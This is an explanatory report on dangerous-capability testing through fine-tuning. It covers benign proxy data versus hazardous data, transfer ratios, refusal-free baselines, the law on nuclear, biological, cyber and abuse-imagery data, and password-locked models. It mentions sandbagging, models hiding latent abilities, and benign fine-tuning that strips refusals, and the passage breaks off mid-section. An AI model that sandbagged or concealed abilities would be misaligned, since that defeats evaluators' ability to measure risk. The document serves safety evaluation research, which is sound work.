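# Benign proxy data and hazardous data in fine-tuning tests of dangerous AI capabilities

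## What evaluators train on and what they want to predict

Companies that build large AI models, and some government institutes, test new models for dangerous capabilities before release. They worry mainly about cyberattacks and biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. In the simplest test, evaluators question the model without training it further. In a more demanding one, they first train it further, as a determined attacker might, and then measure how much it has improved at the dangerous task. Evaluators who do this mostly avoid the material an attacker would most want to use, because it is illegal to possess, classified or too risky to handle. Instead, they train on harmless material that resembles it. The test is useful only to the extent that gains from the harmless material predict gains from the hazardous material.

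*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists as open questions whether and when a model can learn dangerous capabilities from innocuous data, how much data that takes, and how the answers change as models grow.

### Fine-tuning and elicitation

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. A developer first adjusts these numbers by training the model to predict text from an enormous collection. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller, chosen set of data or tasks, and it has two main forms. In supervised fine-tuning, the trainer supplies examples of good answers, and the model becomes more likely to produce answers like them. In reinforcement learning, the trainer supplies tasks and a way to score attempts. The model tries each task many times, and training makes what it did in the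 high-scoring attempts more likely.

The difference matters when a test comes back negative. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) treats a failure of supervised fine-tuning as strong evidence that a model lacks an ability, at least for the strategies that the examples contain. It gives less weight to a failure of reinforcement learning. One plausible reason is that a model that never succeeds earns no reward, so the training has no successful behavior to reinforce. However, Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* points out that a model may do worse by copying people than by working in its own way. On one set of research-engineering tasks, AI agents worked differently from the human participants, calling the scoring function about eight times as often.

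Capability elicitation is the effort to make a model show the most it can do on a task, through prompting, tools or fine-tuning. Redwood Research breaks a capability test into four steps. The evaluator picks a measure of risk, builds a task that resembles the dangerous work or contains easier parts of it, elicits the model's best performance on that task, and extrapolates from the result to the risk. If the concern is a human attacker, the evaluators stand in for that attacker, and Redwood Research judges the quality of the test only by how their labour and skills compare with the attacker's. For fine-tuning, the comparison also has to include training data, because a very good team with the wrong data could still fall short of a mediocre attacker with the right data.

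Some developers have written this kind of effort into their rules. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), in its version of April 2025, evaluators test a variant of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, give it the best available supporting software, and fine-tune it if the company means to publish the parameters. (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that a new version was on the way.)

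### Open-weight models and inability arguments

An open-weight model is one whose parameters are public, so anyone can download, run and fine-tune it. A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can watch for misuse, block accounts and withdraw a faulty version. These measures don't work on copies that others have downloaded.

Safeguards inside the model do not hold up well either. Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's research on AI and biotechnology, says in RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) that her team found it trivial and cheap to strip them from open-weight models. Filtering hazardous material out of the original training data is harder to undo, but AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) reports that for protein models even this does not necessarily withstand fine-tuning. When OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss,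 its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) stated that a rigorous assessment has to cover the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model, including fine-tuning. As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported such tests before release.

Evaluators usually want these tests to support an inability argument, which is a safety argument that a model cannot do a dangerous thing even if its user wants it to. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) contrast this with a control argument, that the model cannot do the dangerous thing given the safeguards around it, and a trustworthiness argument, that the model could do it but will reliably behave well. Releasing a model's weights undermines both alternatives, because users can then remove the safeguards and train away the good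 behaviour. The developer then has to show inability or argue that the release adds little to what attackers can already download.

Clymer and colleagues describe the usual structure of an inability argument. A red team, meaning specialists who play the attacker, works out strategies for causing harm and designs tasks that a model would have to pass to carry them out. The developer shows that the model fails the tasks even after fine-tuning, and argues that fine-tuning reliably brings out any ability the model has. The developer must also argue that the model will stay incapable as people modify it, and that the red team is a fair match for real users. Training data affects nearly all of these premises. Fine-tuning on the wrong material may fail to bring out an ability, and the result is weak evidence of what a user with better material could do.

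Developers can no longer make inability arguments for every model. In *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026), OpenAI placed one of its own models at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the top level in its framework.

### Four kinds of training proxy

Hazardous data is material from the dangerous domain, which an attacker would want to train on. A training proxy is the data an evaluator uses instead, which can be harmless, sanitized, synthetic or from a neighbouring field. Each of these four kinds leaves out something different.

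- General material from the same field, such as university-level biology questions or ordinary laboratory methods. It is plentiful and teaches background that an attacker would need too. It leaves out whatever is specific to causing harm.
- Sanitized material, which starts out as hazardous data and loses its dangerous details, as when an editor strikes the technical particulars from an accident report. The vocabulary and the shape of the problem survive. The trouble is that the deleted part may be exactly the part the attacker lacks.
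- Material from a neighbouring field, for example work on harmless organisms in place of dangerous ones. The evaluator is betting that the skill carries over.
- Synthetic or simulated tasks that someone builds for the purpose. Capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string, are the standard case in cybersecurity. They can imitate the activity closely, though real systems are larger and messier.

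Evaluators often mix different kinds of training data. For their biology tests of gpt-oss in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) combined open biology question sets, organic chemistry questions and a synthetic set of laboratory protocols with planted errors.

Training proxies are hard to rank by closeness to hazardous data because they can be close in different ways. An exercise in finding planted errors has the model do work similar to an attacker's, while a textbook on the right subject covers knowledge an attacker would need. Which similarity matters more depends on what the model lacked before fine-tuning.

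### Two substitutions at once

The target task, the dangerous task the evaluator wants to make a claim about, is about as hard to test as hazardous data is to hold. No responsible laboratory will let people build a weapon to find out whether a model helps them do it. Guerra says that the end-to-end risk is very hard to test, and that teams like hers at RAND rely on "snapshots" of where and how a bad actor could use AI. So evaluators score a test proxy, a harmless task that takes the place of the dangerous one. Wallace and colleagues describe most of their own tests as benign proxies for key bottleneck steps.

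Goemans and colleagues call the move from the real task to the test a substitution, and they attach to it the side-claim that the tasks and test conditions represent the real world. That side-claim needs its own evidence, from expert judgement or baseline experiments. A training proxy needs a similar side-claim, that training on it raises the model's ability about as much as training on hazardous data would.

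Crossing the two choices gives four cases.

| | Score on a test proxy | Score on the target task |
|---|---|---|
| After training on a training proxy | What evaluators usually observe | Seldom observed |
| After training on hazardous data | Seldom observed | What evaluators need to know |

The evaluator has measured the upper left cell (benign training data, harmless test) and wants to make a claim about the lower right one (hazardous training data, dangerous task). If the two differ, the measured result alone doesn't show which substitution caused the difference. The remaining cells would help to separate the two effects. Comparing the two left cells shows what hazardous data adds on the same test, and comparing the two upper cells shows how well the harmless test tracks the dangerous task with the same training.

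An evaluator who has both comparisons still could not safely add them, because the two substitutions can interact. Hazardous data may teach a model precisely the details that a harmless test does not cover. Hazardous training would then appear to make little difference in the left column and a large one in the right.

The cell that evaluators need also depends on the attacker. An attacker who cannot get hazardous data will train on harmless material too, so the upper right cell is the relevant one for that attacker. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much of an obstacle finding training data is. Wallace and colleagues point out that someone could also make a model more dangerous unintentionally, by fine-tuning it for ordinary science or security work.

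### The transfer ratio and the refusal-free baseline

The two cells on the right give a natural measure of how good a training proxy is. The transfer ratio is the gain on the target task from proxy training, divided by the gain on it from hazardous training, with the same starting model. (The name is a label of convenience; evaluators have no standard metric of this kind.) If S₀ is the starting model's score on the target task, S₁ its score after proxy training and S₂ its score after hazardous training, then

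transfer ratio = (S₁ − S₀) / (S₂ − S₀).

A ratio of 1 means that the proxy data improved the model as much as the hazardous data did. A ratio of 0 means that it had no effect, and a negative ratio means that it made the model worse. The ratio can exceed 1, for instance if the harmless data is much more plentiful or much cleaner. It is specific to one model, one target task and one amount of training, and there is no reason to expect it to stay the same when any of these changes. It is also unstable when hazardous training adds little, because the denominator is then close to zero. To measure it, evaluators must either train on the hazardous data or substitute a harmless field for the dangerous one and hope that the result carries over.

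Developers train their models to decline dangerous requests, and most tests count a declined question as a wrong answer. Fine-tuning can reduce the tendency to refuse while also teaching the subject, so a higher score may partly reflect fewer refusals. The sensible starting point is therefore a refusal-free baseline, a version of the model that no longer declines requests but has had no training in the domain. Wallace and colleagues built one with a separate round of training aimed only at refusals, which brought the refusal rate on unsafe requests close to zero without hurting general ability. METR (2025), an AI evaluation organisation that reviewed their methods, had asked OpenAI to say which failures came from refusal and which from lack of capability.

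An example with invented numbers shows what goes wrong without such a baseline. Suppose the target task is a test of 100 questions.

| Version of the model (invented numbers) | Questions declined | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Released model | 75 | 10 |
| Refusal-free baseline | 0 | 40 |
| Baseline after proxy training | 0 | 46 |
| Baseline after hazardous training | 0 | 60 |

The released model attempts 25 of the 100 questions and gets 10 right, or 40 per cent. The refusal-free baseline has the same knowledge and success rate but attempts all 100, so it gets 40 right. The proxy-trained model gets 46. Of its 36-point gain over the released model, 30 points come from questions the released model could already answer but declined, and only 6 come from what proxy training taught it. Hazardous training would have taught it enough to gain 20 points over the baseline. An evaluator who compares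 the proxy-trained model with the released one may well wrongly conclude that harmless data taught the model a good deal of dangerous skill.

The same mistake makes the proxy look like a better substitute for hazardous data than it is. The transfer ratio is 36/50, or 0.72, when measured from the released model, but 6/20, or 0.30, when measured from the refusal-free baseline. Removing refusals adds 30 points to both the numerator and the denominator, which raises any ratio between 0 and 1. An evaluator who trusted the 0.72 would think that hazardous data gives an attacker about 1.4 times the gain from the proxy, when the true figure in the example is more than three times.

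The harmless questions used as test proxies seldom provoke refusals. Of the four main biology tests that Wallace and colleagues ran, only one drew more than a few refusals from the safety-trained model. The same fine-tuning can therefore raise scores sharply on a test that sounds dangerous and barely change them on one that sounds harmless, with no difference in what the model has learned.

Removing refusals may not remove everything that holds a model back. Redwood Research lists other possibilities: a lingering aversion to harmful tasks, a habit of answering as a human would, and sandbagging, which is strategic underperformance on a test. General training against refusals should overcome the aversion if it includes some dangerous tasks, but the model could still sandbag on a handful of important ones. The baseline would then be too low, and evaluators would credit the later domain training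 with skill the model already had.

### Two possible errors

A proxy result can understate what an attacker would gain. The attacker may have details that the proxy left out, more data, or better methods a year later. OpenAI treats any one-time elicitation as a lower bound because methods may improve. Wallace and colleagues say their own tests may have produced underestimates, partly because their training sets were small and had patchy coverage.

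A proxy result can also overstate the gain. An evaluator may count removed refusals as new skill, or use a test that is easier than the real task. METR reports that an earlier version of one test, on finding errors in biological protocols, overestimated performance before a corrected version replaced it. Evaluators may also be better at training models than the attackers they stand in for. Understating the gain may lead a developer to release a dangerous model, which the developer cannot recall if the weights are open, while overstating it may lead the developer to withhold or restrict a model that people could have used safely. Both errors can occur in the same test, one through the training data and the other through the task, and they may cancel out, making the result accurate by accident.

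## Why evaluators rarely train on the real material

Evaluators avoid some hazardous data because possessing it is a crime, and some because they would need a clearance or a licence to hold it. They could lawfully train on much of the rest but choose not to. Outright bans are fairly narrow. Imagery of child sexual abuse is the clearest example of banned data, while in biology and chemistry the criminal law deals mostly with materials and acts. A laboratory that fine-tuned a model on published virology papers would normally break no law.

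How to interpret a proxy result depends on why evaluators didn't train on the hazardous data. A law that keeps the data from evaluators also keeps it from some attackers, and a proxy-trained model may fairly represent what those attackers could build. If evaluators could have used the data but chose not to, an attacker can still train on it.

### Nuclear weapons: information that starts out secret

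Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1954, nuclear weapons information can be secret before any official has seen it, whereas other government information becomes secret when an official classifies it. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* defines Restricted Data as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (essentially plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy, except data the government has removed from the category. New information that fits this definition is treated as classified until the Department of Energy's classification director has ruled on it.

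Lawyers call such information "born secret". According to Zhang and Henderson, in *AI “Born Secret”?*, the doctrine applies even to a student who discovers the information independently. The regulations, however, limit how the Department of Energy may classify what a private person has produced. Only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary can make that decision, in writing, and the department must then notify the public of it. The classification director also may not classify new information if there is significant doubt about the need. A company that has used only public sources is therefore in an uncertain legal position, and its lawyers will probably advise it not to take the risk.

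In the best-known court case, the government sued in 1979 to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, had pieced it together from interviews and public material. The government argued that the danger lay in setting out certain concepts together for the first time, and the court granted a preliminary injunction. The government dropped the case later that year, after other publications had printed similar material, so no appeals court ruled on the doctrine and the uncertainty remains. The government's argument fits training data fairly well, because a fine-tuning set is a compilation and the regulations allow compilations to be classified.

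The criminal provisions depend on what a person does and intends. The section of the U.S. Code on *Communication of Restricted Data* covers anyone who has a document or information "involving or incorporating" such data, lawfully or not. Passing it on with intent to injure the United States or benefit a foreign nation can bring life imprisonment, and Zhang and Henderson note that a person who passes it on with only reason to believe it will serve to injure the country can also face prison. Under *Receipt of Restricted Data*, acquiring the data is a crime only if the person intends to injure the country or help a foreign one. A developer whose web-scraped training data happens to contain a leaked weapons document has not committed that offence, though publishing the resulting model is riskier.

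These rules also make it harder to build a good proxy. A leak does not automatically declassify anything, and people with access to Restricted Data may not confirm whether a public document is secret or technically accurate. So an evaluator who wants a dataset that stops just short of the hazardous material can't simply ask a weapons physicist where the limit is. As a rough guide, the regulations presume that basic science, most civilian reactor technology and general descriptions of production processes are unclassified, and that detailed weapon designs and the details of critical production steps are Restricted Data. An evaluator without access has to build a training proxy from the unclassified areas, so the law does much to separate the proxy from the hazardous data.

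### A model trained on Restricted Data

Some private parties can get access to Restricted Data. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Permits for Access to Restricted Data* sets out how to apply and on what terms the Department of Energy grants a permit. But if a company obtained a permit and fine-tuned a model on the data it was allowed to see, what would the legal status of the resulting parameters be?

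Zhang and Henderson think that whether a model's weights are born secret may depend on who can access them. If the public could retrieve nuclear secrets from a model, the weights themselves might be born secret, or at least the part that contains the information. If the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and can stop the model from revealing the secrets, perhaps only the outputs would be born secret. That would make the same training much more serious for an open-weight model.

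It is sensible to assume that the fine-tuned copy is secret. It would have to stay on approved computers, with access limited to cleared staff, and the evaluator might be unable to publish even the score. The experiment is still possible, and it is easiest with open-weight models, because a government laboratory can download one and train it on its own secure computers without the developer's help. For a closed model, the company would have to hand over the weights or bring its own equipment and staff up to the government's security standards.

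### Biology and chemistry: agents, weapons and exports

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bind states, which pass criminal laws to implement them. The US biological weapons statute makes it a crime to develop, acquire or possess a biological agent, a toxin or a delivery system for use as a weapon, and a parallel statute covers chemical weapons. US rules on "select agents", the pathogens and toxins that the government considers most dangerous, apply to the organisms, the toxins and some of their genetic material. A collection of papers falls into none of these categories. Whoever compiled it could still commit a crime by knowingly helping someone build a weapon, but that would depend on what they did and knew, as it would if they had supplied a textbook.

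A few laws do apply to text. US federal law forbids teaching people how to make a weapon of mass destruction, or distributing information about it, if the person sharing it intends a violent crime or knows that the recipient does. Britain's Terrorism Act 2000 goes further and makes it an offence to possess information of a kind likely to be useful to a terrorist, with a defence for people who have a reasonable excuse, including academic research. A professional evaluator would probably have such an excuse, but would have to rely on it as a defence, which is less comfortable than having committed no offence.

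Export controls matter more in daily practice. The US Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover goods, software and technical know-how with both civilian and military uses. The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover arms and related technical data, including chemical and biological agents under Category XIV. Neither set of rules bans Americans from possessing the information, but both can require a licence to send it abroad. Both also treat releasing it to a foreign national inside the United States as an export, which lawyers call a "deemed export". AI companies employ many foreign nationals, and if one of them opened a file of controlled technical data on a shared computing cluster, the company could have made an illegal export.

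Both sets of rules exempt public information, so they apply only to unpublished know-how, which may well be the part of the hazardous data that a proxy most needs to imitate. It is less clear whether a model fine-tuned on controlled data would itself count as controlled. A cautious company would assume so and decide that the experiment was not worth the trouble of keeping the model away from foreign staff.

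### Cyber: a law about acts

Computer-misuse law mainly punishes what people do to other people's machines. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to enter a computer without authorisation or to damage one by sending it code. The act does not make it a crime in itself to hold exploit code, which takes advantage of a flaw in other software, or to train a model on it. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 also covers people who make, supply or obtain such tools, but only if they intend or expect someone to commit an offence with them. Export rules also restrict some hacking software.

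Security researchers routinely publish descriptions of flaws, and often working exploits. An evaluator can train a model on this material and then test it with real attacks on a system whose owner has agreed. Proxies in cybersecurity can therefore come much closer to the dangerous task than proxies in biology can, because the equivalent final step in biology would be making a weapon.

### Limits that evaluators set themselves

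Much of the biology that worries evaluators is in open journals and databases, but they avoid training on it mostly because of information hazards, the risks that come from spreading true information. A fine-tuning experiment produces a dataset and a fine-tuned model, and either can leak. The dataset is more useful to an attacker than its sources because someone with expertise has found, checked and ordered the material. If an evaluator makes a dangerous model to show that an attacker could make one, a leak would save the attacker the work.

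Because of this concern, the developers of two large biological models chose to leave some viral data out of the original training. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) report in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* that ESM3, which generates proteins, was trained without viral proteins, and that Evo 2, which models genomes, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants, fungi and their relatives). Some of the same researchers later fine-tuned Evo 2 on sequences from human-infecting viruses that its developers had left out, as other groups could also choose to do.

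Test questions raise the same concern. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) published *The WMDP Benchmark* (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They aimed the questions at knowledge that leads up to hazardous knowledge or is closely related to it, removed sensitive items before release, and checked the set against export rules. A public benchmark needed this screening, but it limits what a score can show. A model that does well knows material close to the hazardous knowledge, but evaluators can only infer whether it has the hazardous knowledge itself. An evaluator who fine-tunes on harmless biology and then tests with WMDP is using proxies for both the training data and the test.

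Voluntary limits may well be justified even if they make the measurements worse. The expected benefit of one more accurate evaluation could easily be smaller than the expected harm from a leak, particularly at a company whose security is designed to protect trade secrets. But nobody can compare the two properly without knowing how far off the proxy results are, and the limits stop people from finding out.

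### What official guidance recommends

The fullest official advice on using proxies is in the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1), a second draft from January 2025. NIST's announcement, *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, describes the draft's practices as voluntary. The draft acknowledges that imitating an attacker realistically can be too dangerous or unethical to attempt, and it sorts test tasks by how they relate to the misuse the evaluator is worried about.

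| Relation to the misuse task | Example from the guidance |
|---|---|
| Close match | An authorised attempt to break into a real IT system |
| Safe proxy, changed to lower the risk but needing the same capabilities | Helping a person make a safe biological agent with properties similar to a dangerous one |
| Subtask | Having novices carry out an especially difficult step of a dual-use laboratory protocol |
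| Task needing similar capabilities | Generating explicit video of adults, as partial evidence about video of minors |
| Simpler task | Finding security flaws in short snippets of code |

For chemistry and biology, the institute regards close matches and safe proxies as the most direct measurements, and says organisations typically prefer safe proxies when the task is making a dangerous agent. Subtasks and tasks that need similar capabilities are the second-best choice. If a model fails a subtask, that can be strong evidence that it would fail the whole task. Simpler tasks have become less useful because the best models already match human experts on many of them. The institute suggests having scientific and national-security experts check how performance on the substitute relates to performance on the real task. It also suggests that evaluators use several substitutes and compare the results.

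The draft also includes a rule to avoid underestimating risk. When a red team attacks a model's safeguards through a proxy task, the task should be at least as easy as achieving the real-world outcome. A team that fails at the proxy would then presumably have failed at the real task too. Evaluators can often make a test easier by giving hints or splitting a long task into pieces.

The equivalent for training data, which is much harder to arrange, would be a proxy that teaches the model at least as much of the dangerous skill as the hazardous data would. Evaluators can use more data, cleaner data and better engineering than an attacker has, and hope that this makes up for what the proxy lacks. But if the hazardous data contains a fact that the model needs and can't work out, no number of harmless examples is sure to supply it. The institute recommends fine-tuning to get the best performance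 out of a model, and tells evaluators to allow for any gap between their own resources and an attacker's. But its five categories describe tasks, so an evaluator who uses them to justify a test still has to justify the training set separately.

### Access through governments

Governments can hold hazardous material that companies cannot, and some have begun to test models themselves. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported on work between the AI company Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department that looks after the nuclear arsenal. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI had signed agreements with the U.S. AI Safety Institute (renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, in 2025) to test their models for national-security risks before release. In an October 2024 memorandum,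 the president had called on the Energy Department and other agencies to run AI safety tests in classified settings.

This arrangement solves part of the problem, because officials who know the secrets can judge whether a model's answer is dangerous, which an uncleared evaluator can't do reliably. It brings the test closer to the target task, but the training data stays the same unless the officials also fine-tune the model on secret material, which they don't need to do to question a finished model. Britain's AI Security Institute, as part of the government, is also well placed to work with defence and security agencies. It and its American counterpart ran joint pilot studies in which models did better on DNA and protein tasks once they had programming and bioinformatics tools. This is useful evidence about elicitation, but it doesn't show how much hazardous training data would add.

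For biology, the most developed proposal would control the data itself. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest five Biosecurity Data Levels, from 0 to 4. The vast majority of biological data would fall in level 0, which has no restrictions. Level 1 covers data from which a model could learn the general patterns of viruses that infect eukaryotes. The upper levels cover data linking viruses to traits such as host range, transmissibility and immune evasion, with level 4 for variants from potentially pandemic families that are more dangerous than the known natural forms. The restrictions would apply to newly created data, and officials would lift them for a pathogen causing a significant ongoing outbreak. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), published in *Science*, likewise recommends that governments and funders restrict only a narrow set of pathogen data and reassess the limits regularly.

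Researchers would use the most sensitive data inside trusted research environments, which are secure computing systems to which approved users bring their code and from which only checked results may leave. Health researchers already work this way with patient records. For AI, Bloomfield and colleagues would also bar researchers from taking out the raw weights of any model trained on high-hazard data. An evaluator could then, in principle, fine-tune a model on hazardous data, measure the gain and take out only that measurement, which is the denominator of the transfer ratio. The obstacle is partly practical, since existing trusted research environments have not handled large AI training runs.

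Bloomfield and colleagues' proposal assumes that a model needs data closely related to a capability to acquire it, and they say they would have to revise its levels if models generalise well from other data. Evaluators who train on proxies hope for roughly the opposite, that harmless data will bring out most of the dangerous skill. Restricting hazardous data protects less if proxies work well, but if they work badly, past proxy tests have probably understated what an attacker with that data could do. Strict controls would make proxy results more relevant, because fewer attackers would have anything better to train on. Bloomfield and colleagues also say that controlling the data needed for adversarial fine-tuning would ease concerns about open release.

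There is disagreement about how far such schemes should go. Yassif, of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), considers it unresolved whether they should cover only data linked to human pathogens or much more. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) raises the public health concern in its title, and the exemption for outbreaks addresses it only if officials act quickly. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) would instead control access to the tools, with users verified according to each tool's risk. That could limit who uses a dangerous model, but an evaluator would still need a source of hazardous training data.

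### The British law on testing for child-abuse imagery

Possessing or making child-abuse imagery is a crime, so a developer who tests whether an image model can produce it risks committing the offence the test is meant to prevent. *Government to allow testing of AI systems to prevent child sexual abuse material* (2025), by the British campaign group CARE, says that criminal liability had kept developers from doing this testing at all.

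In November 2025, the UK government proposed a "technology testing defence" for people who test AI models for this imagery, for extreme pornography and for intimate images made without consent. Lord Hanson, a Home Office minister, described it in his *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (2025). Technology companies and child-protection charities could become authorised testers. The government planned to put the details in secondary legislation (regulations that ministers make under an act). It also wanted to keep the power to create a new offence, punishable by a fine, for authorised testers who substantially break their safety conditions.

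Parliament has since passed the act containing the measure, but that alone does not permit testing. DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a law firm's briefing of 3 July, reports that the act received Royal Assent on 29 April and that only certain provisions came into force on 29 June. Testers also need the regulations that define the defence and its conditions.

The precedent is narrow because the defence is for testing what a model can produce. Fine-tuning a model on illegal images would be a much bigger step. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) factsheet explains that the same act creates an offence covering AI models that someone has optimised to create such imagery. Britain has therefore moved to permit some testing while criminalising the kind of model that hazardous fine-tuning would create.

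### For and against a legal safe harbour

A safe harbour is a rule that protects people from liability if they meet set conditions. For dangerous-capability tests, it might protect an approved evaluator who trains on hazardous data in a secure facility and destroys the model afterwards.

The best argument for a safe harbour is that attackers ignore the rules that restrict evaluators, so developers must decide on releases without knowing what the worst users could do. Private arrangements can't replace one. The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests that developers consider protecting red teams by waiving terms of service and legal liability, but a company can waive only its own claims and cannot excuse anyone from the Atomic Energy Act. Zhang and Henderson add that informal conversations with the government may work for a handful of large laboratories, while smaller developers need a clear process.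 They also note that a developer's public warnings about nuclear risk could help prosecutors show that it had reason to believe its model was dangerous. By the same logic, careful testing could create evidence against the tester, and a safe harbour would remove that reason to avoid testing.

The British testing plan had support from the Internet Watch Foundation, which works to get child sexual abuse imagery removed. Its head, Kerry Smith, said the government's announcement could be a vital step towards making AI products safe before release, as Greenberg reported in *UK Gov Approves Testing of AI to Curb Child Sex Abuse Imagery*.

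Legal protection would not, however, make a leak less harmful. Each approved evaluator would be one more place that holds the data and, for a while, a model trained on it. A broad exemption might also attract people who want the material for its own sake, and the British government's wish to keep a criminal penalty in reserve suggests that it takes the risk of misconduct by authorised testers seriously. A more basic objection is that immunity would change little in biology and chemistry, where evaluators could already legally train on a great deal of published material. They lack a safe place to do the work and, in some cases, an export licence.

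On balance, there seems to be a good case for having a few government-run or government-approved facilities compare the results of proxy training and hazardous training on selected models and publish the ratio, or an approximate one if the exact figure were sensitive. Legal protection would matter most for nuclear work, where the law applies to the information itself, and much less for biology. The ratio might not hold for other models and tasks, but it would give other evaluators a measurement to work from, whereas now they mostly have to guess.

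## What fine-tuning changes: refusals, latent ability and new knowledge

Without measured transfer ratios, evaluators have to judge a training proxy by what fine-tuning does to a model. A score can rise because the model becomes more willing to attempt the task, because it starts to show latent ability (knowledge or skill it already had but did not use), or because it learns something new. Evaluators cannot tell these apart from the score alone.

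Harmless data can probably roughly match hazardous data at removing refusals, and often at bringing out latent ability, but it can teach only part of the new knowledge that hazardous data can. How well a proxy predicts an attacker's gain therefore depends heavily on whether the model was limited by refusals, untapped ability or missing knowledge.

Distinguishing latent ability from new knowledge requires a rule. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) say that a model has an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, and that a prompt is reasonable only if it does not supply the ability itself. For example, a prompt can ask a model to translate French words as a professional translator would, but it can't include a French dictionary. A similar rule works for fine-tuning. If the training examples neither contain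 nor imply the answer to a test question, a model that gets it right without guessing must have already known the answer.

### Willingness

Fine-tuning on harmless examples often weakens a model's refusals, even though the examples contain nothing about accepting dangerous requests. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reviews experiments in which innocuous, general-purpose data partly removed a chat model's safety training, including one that used a set of school mathematics problems. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that training on the same problems made two newer models substantially less safe, though training on harmful material reduced their safety more.

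Refusal seems to be fairly separate from the rest of what a model does, which would explain why it is so easy to disturb. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning speech-input models on harmless data suppressed their refusals but left intact their ability to detect harmful requests. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) attributes the loss of refusals to damage in an output-side mechanism, and argues that this also explains why refusals are easy to restore.

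An experiment on AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser, shows how this makes before-and-after scores confusing. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) trained three open-weight models on ordinary demonstrations of web browsing, then tested them on harmless web tasks and on a separate set of harmful ones.

| Model (before → after fine-tuning) | Harmless tasks completed | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
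|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2% → 22% | 24% → 62% | 32% → 8% |
| GLM-4-9B | 5% → 17% | 27% → 54% | 3% → 5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3% → 7% | 14% → 57% | 3% → 13% |

The Llama model's refusals fell by three quarters after fine-tuning, but this does not explain all of its improvement on harmful tasks. The original model refused only 32 per cent of these tasks, and fine-tuning raised its success rate by 38 percentage points. Even if every refusal had turned into a success, at least 6 points must have come from tasks the model had attempted before and failed. The other two models rarely refused before fine-tuning and refused slightly more often afterwards, yet their harmful successes at least doubled. Most of that gain probably came from greater skill at operating a browser, which is much the same for harmful and harmless tasks.

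Qwen's results are harder to explain, because it improved by only 4 points on the harmless tasks but by 43 on the harmful ones. The harmless tasks may have been harder. The original model may also have been underperforming on harmful tasks without openly refusing, which would not show up in a refusal rate.

Hahm and colleagues also found that the fine-tuned Llama model could still refuse. When they made it start every answer with "I can't", it refused all the harmful web tasks, but it also completed fewer than half as many harmless tasks as before. Fine-tuning had mainly changed how the model began its answers, making it much more likely to open by starting the task than by declining it.

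Comparing against a refusal-free baseline avoids counting lost refusals as part of such a gain. Another check, which takes little extra work, is to fine-tune a second copy of the model on something irrelevant, such as school mathematics, for about as long as the first. If the second copy also improves on the dangerous test, the evaluator shouldn't attribute that much of the first copy's gain to the content of the proxy data.

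### Password-locked models

Latent ability is hard to study in ordinary models because researchers don't know in advance which abilities a model has but doesn't show. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore hid abilities on purpose, by training a capable model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They knew how well the locked model scored with the password, so they could measure how much of that score fine-tuning recovered without it.

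They locked models on programming problems, competition mathematics, explanations of errors in code, and a broad multiple-choice test of school and university subjects. The models had about 7 billion parameters, which was small even in 2024.

A few good demonstrations were often enough to unlock the hidden abilities. On tasks with long answers, a single worked example frequently recovered most of the hidden performance. The multiple-choice test took a few hundred examples. Greenblatt and colleagues think this is because a one-letter answer carries less information than a whole solution and is easier to memorise.

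The carry-over between subjects matters more for proxies. The team fine-tuned locked models on examples from one part of a field and scored them on the rest. In mathematics, training on one topic or one level of difficulty unlocked all the others. In the multiple-choice test, the carry-over was usually good but varied with the subject. When the team locked one model on both programming and mathematics, examples from either field unlocked both, even when each field had its own password, which should have made the two easier to separate.

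Greenblatt and colleagues suggest as one interpretation that the model represents "the correct answer" in general more strongly than the correct answer in a particular field, such as biology. Demonstrations from one field would then push it towards answering correctly in every field. If that is right, harmless proxy data can bring out dangerous knowledge, provided that the model already has the knowledge and that something general is suppressing it.

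Fine-tuning failed in three situations that an evaluator could easily meet.

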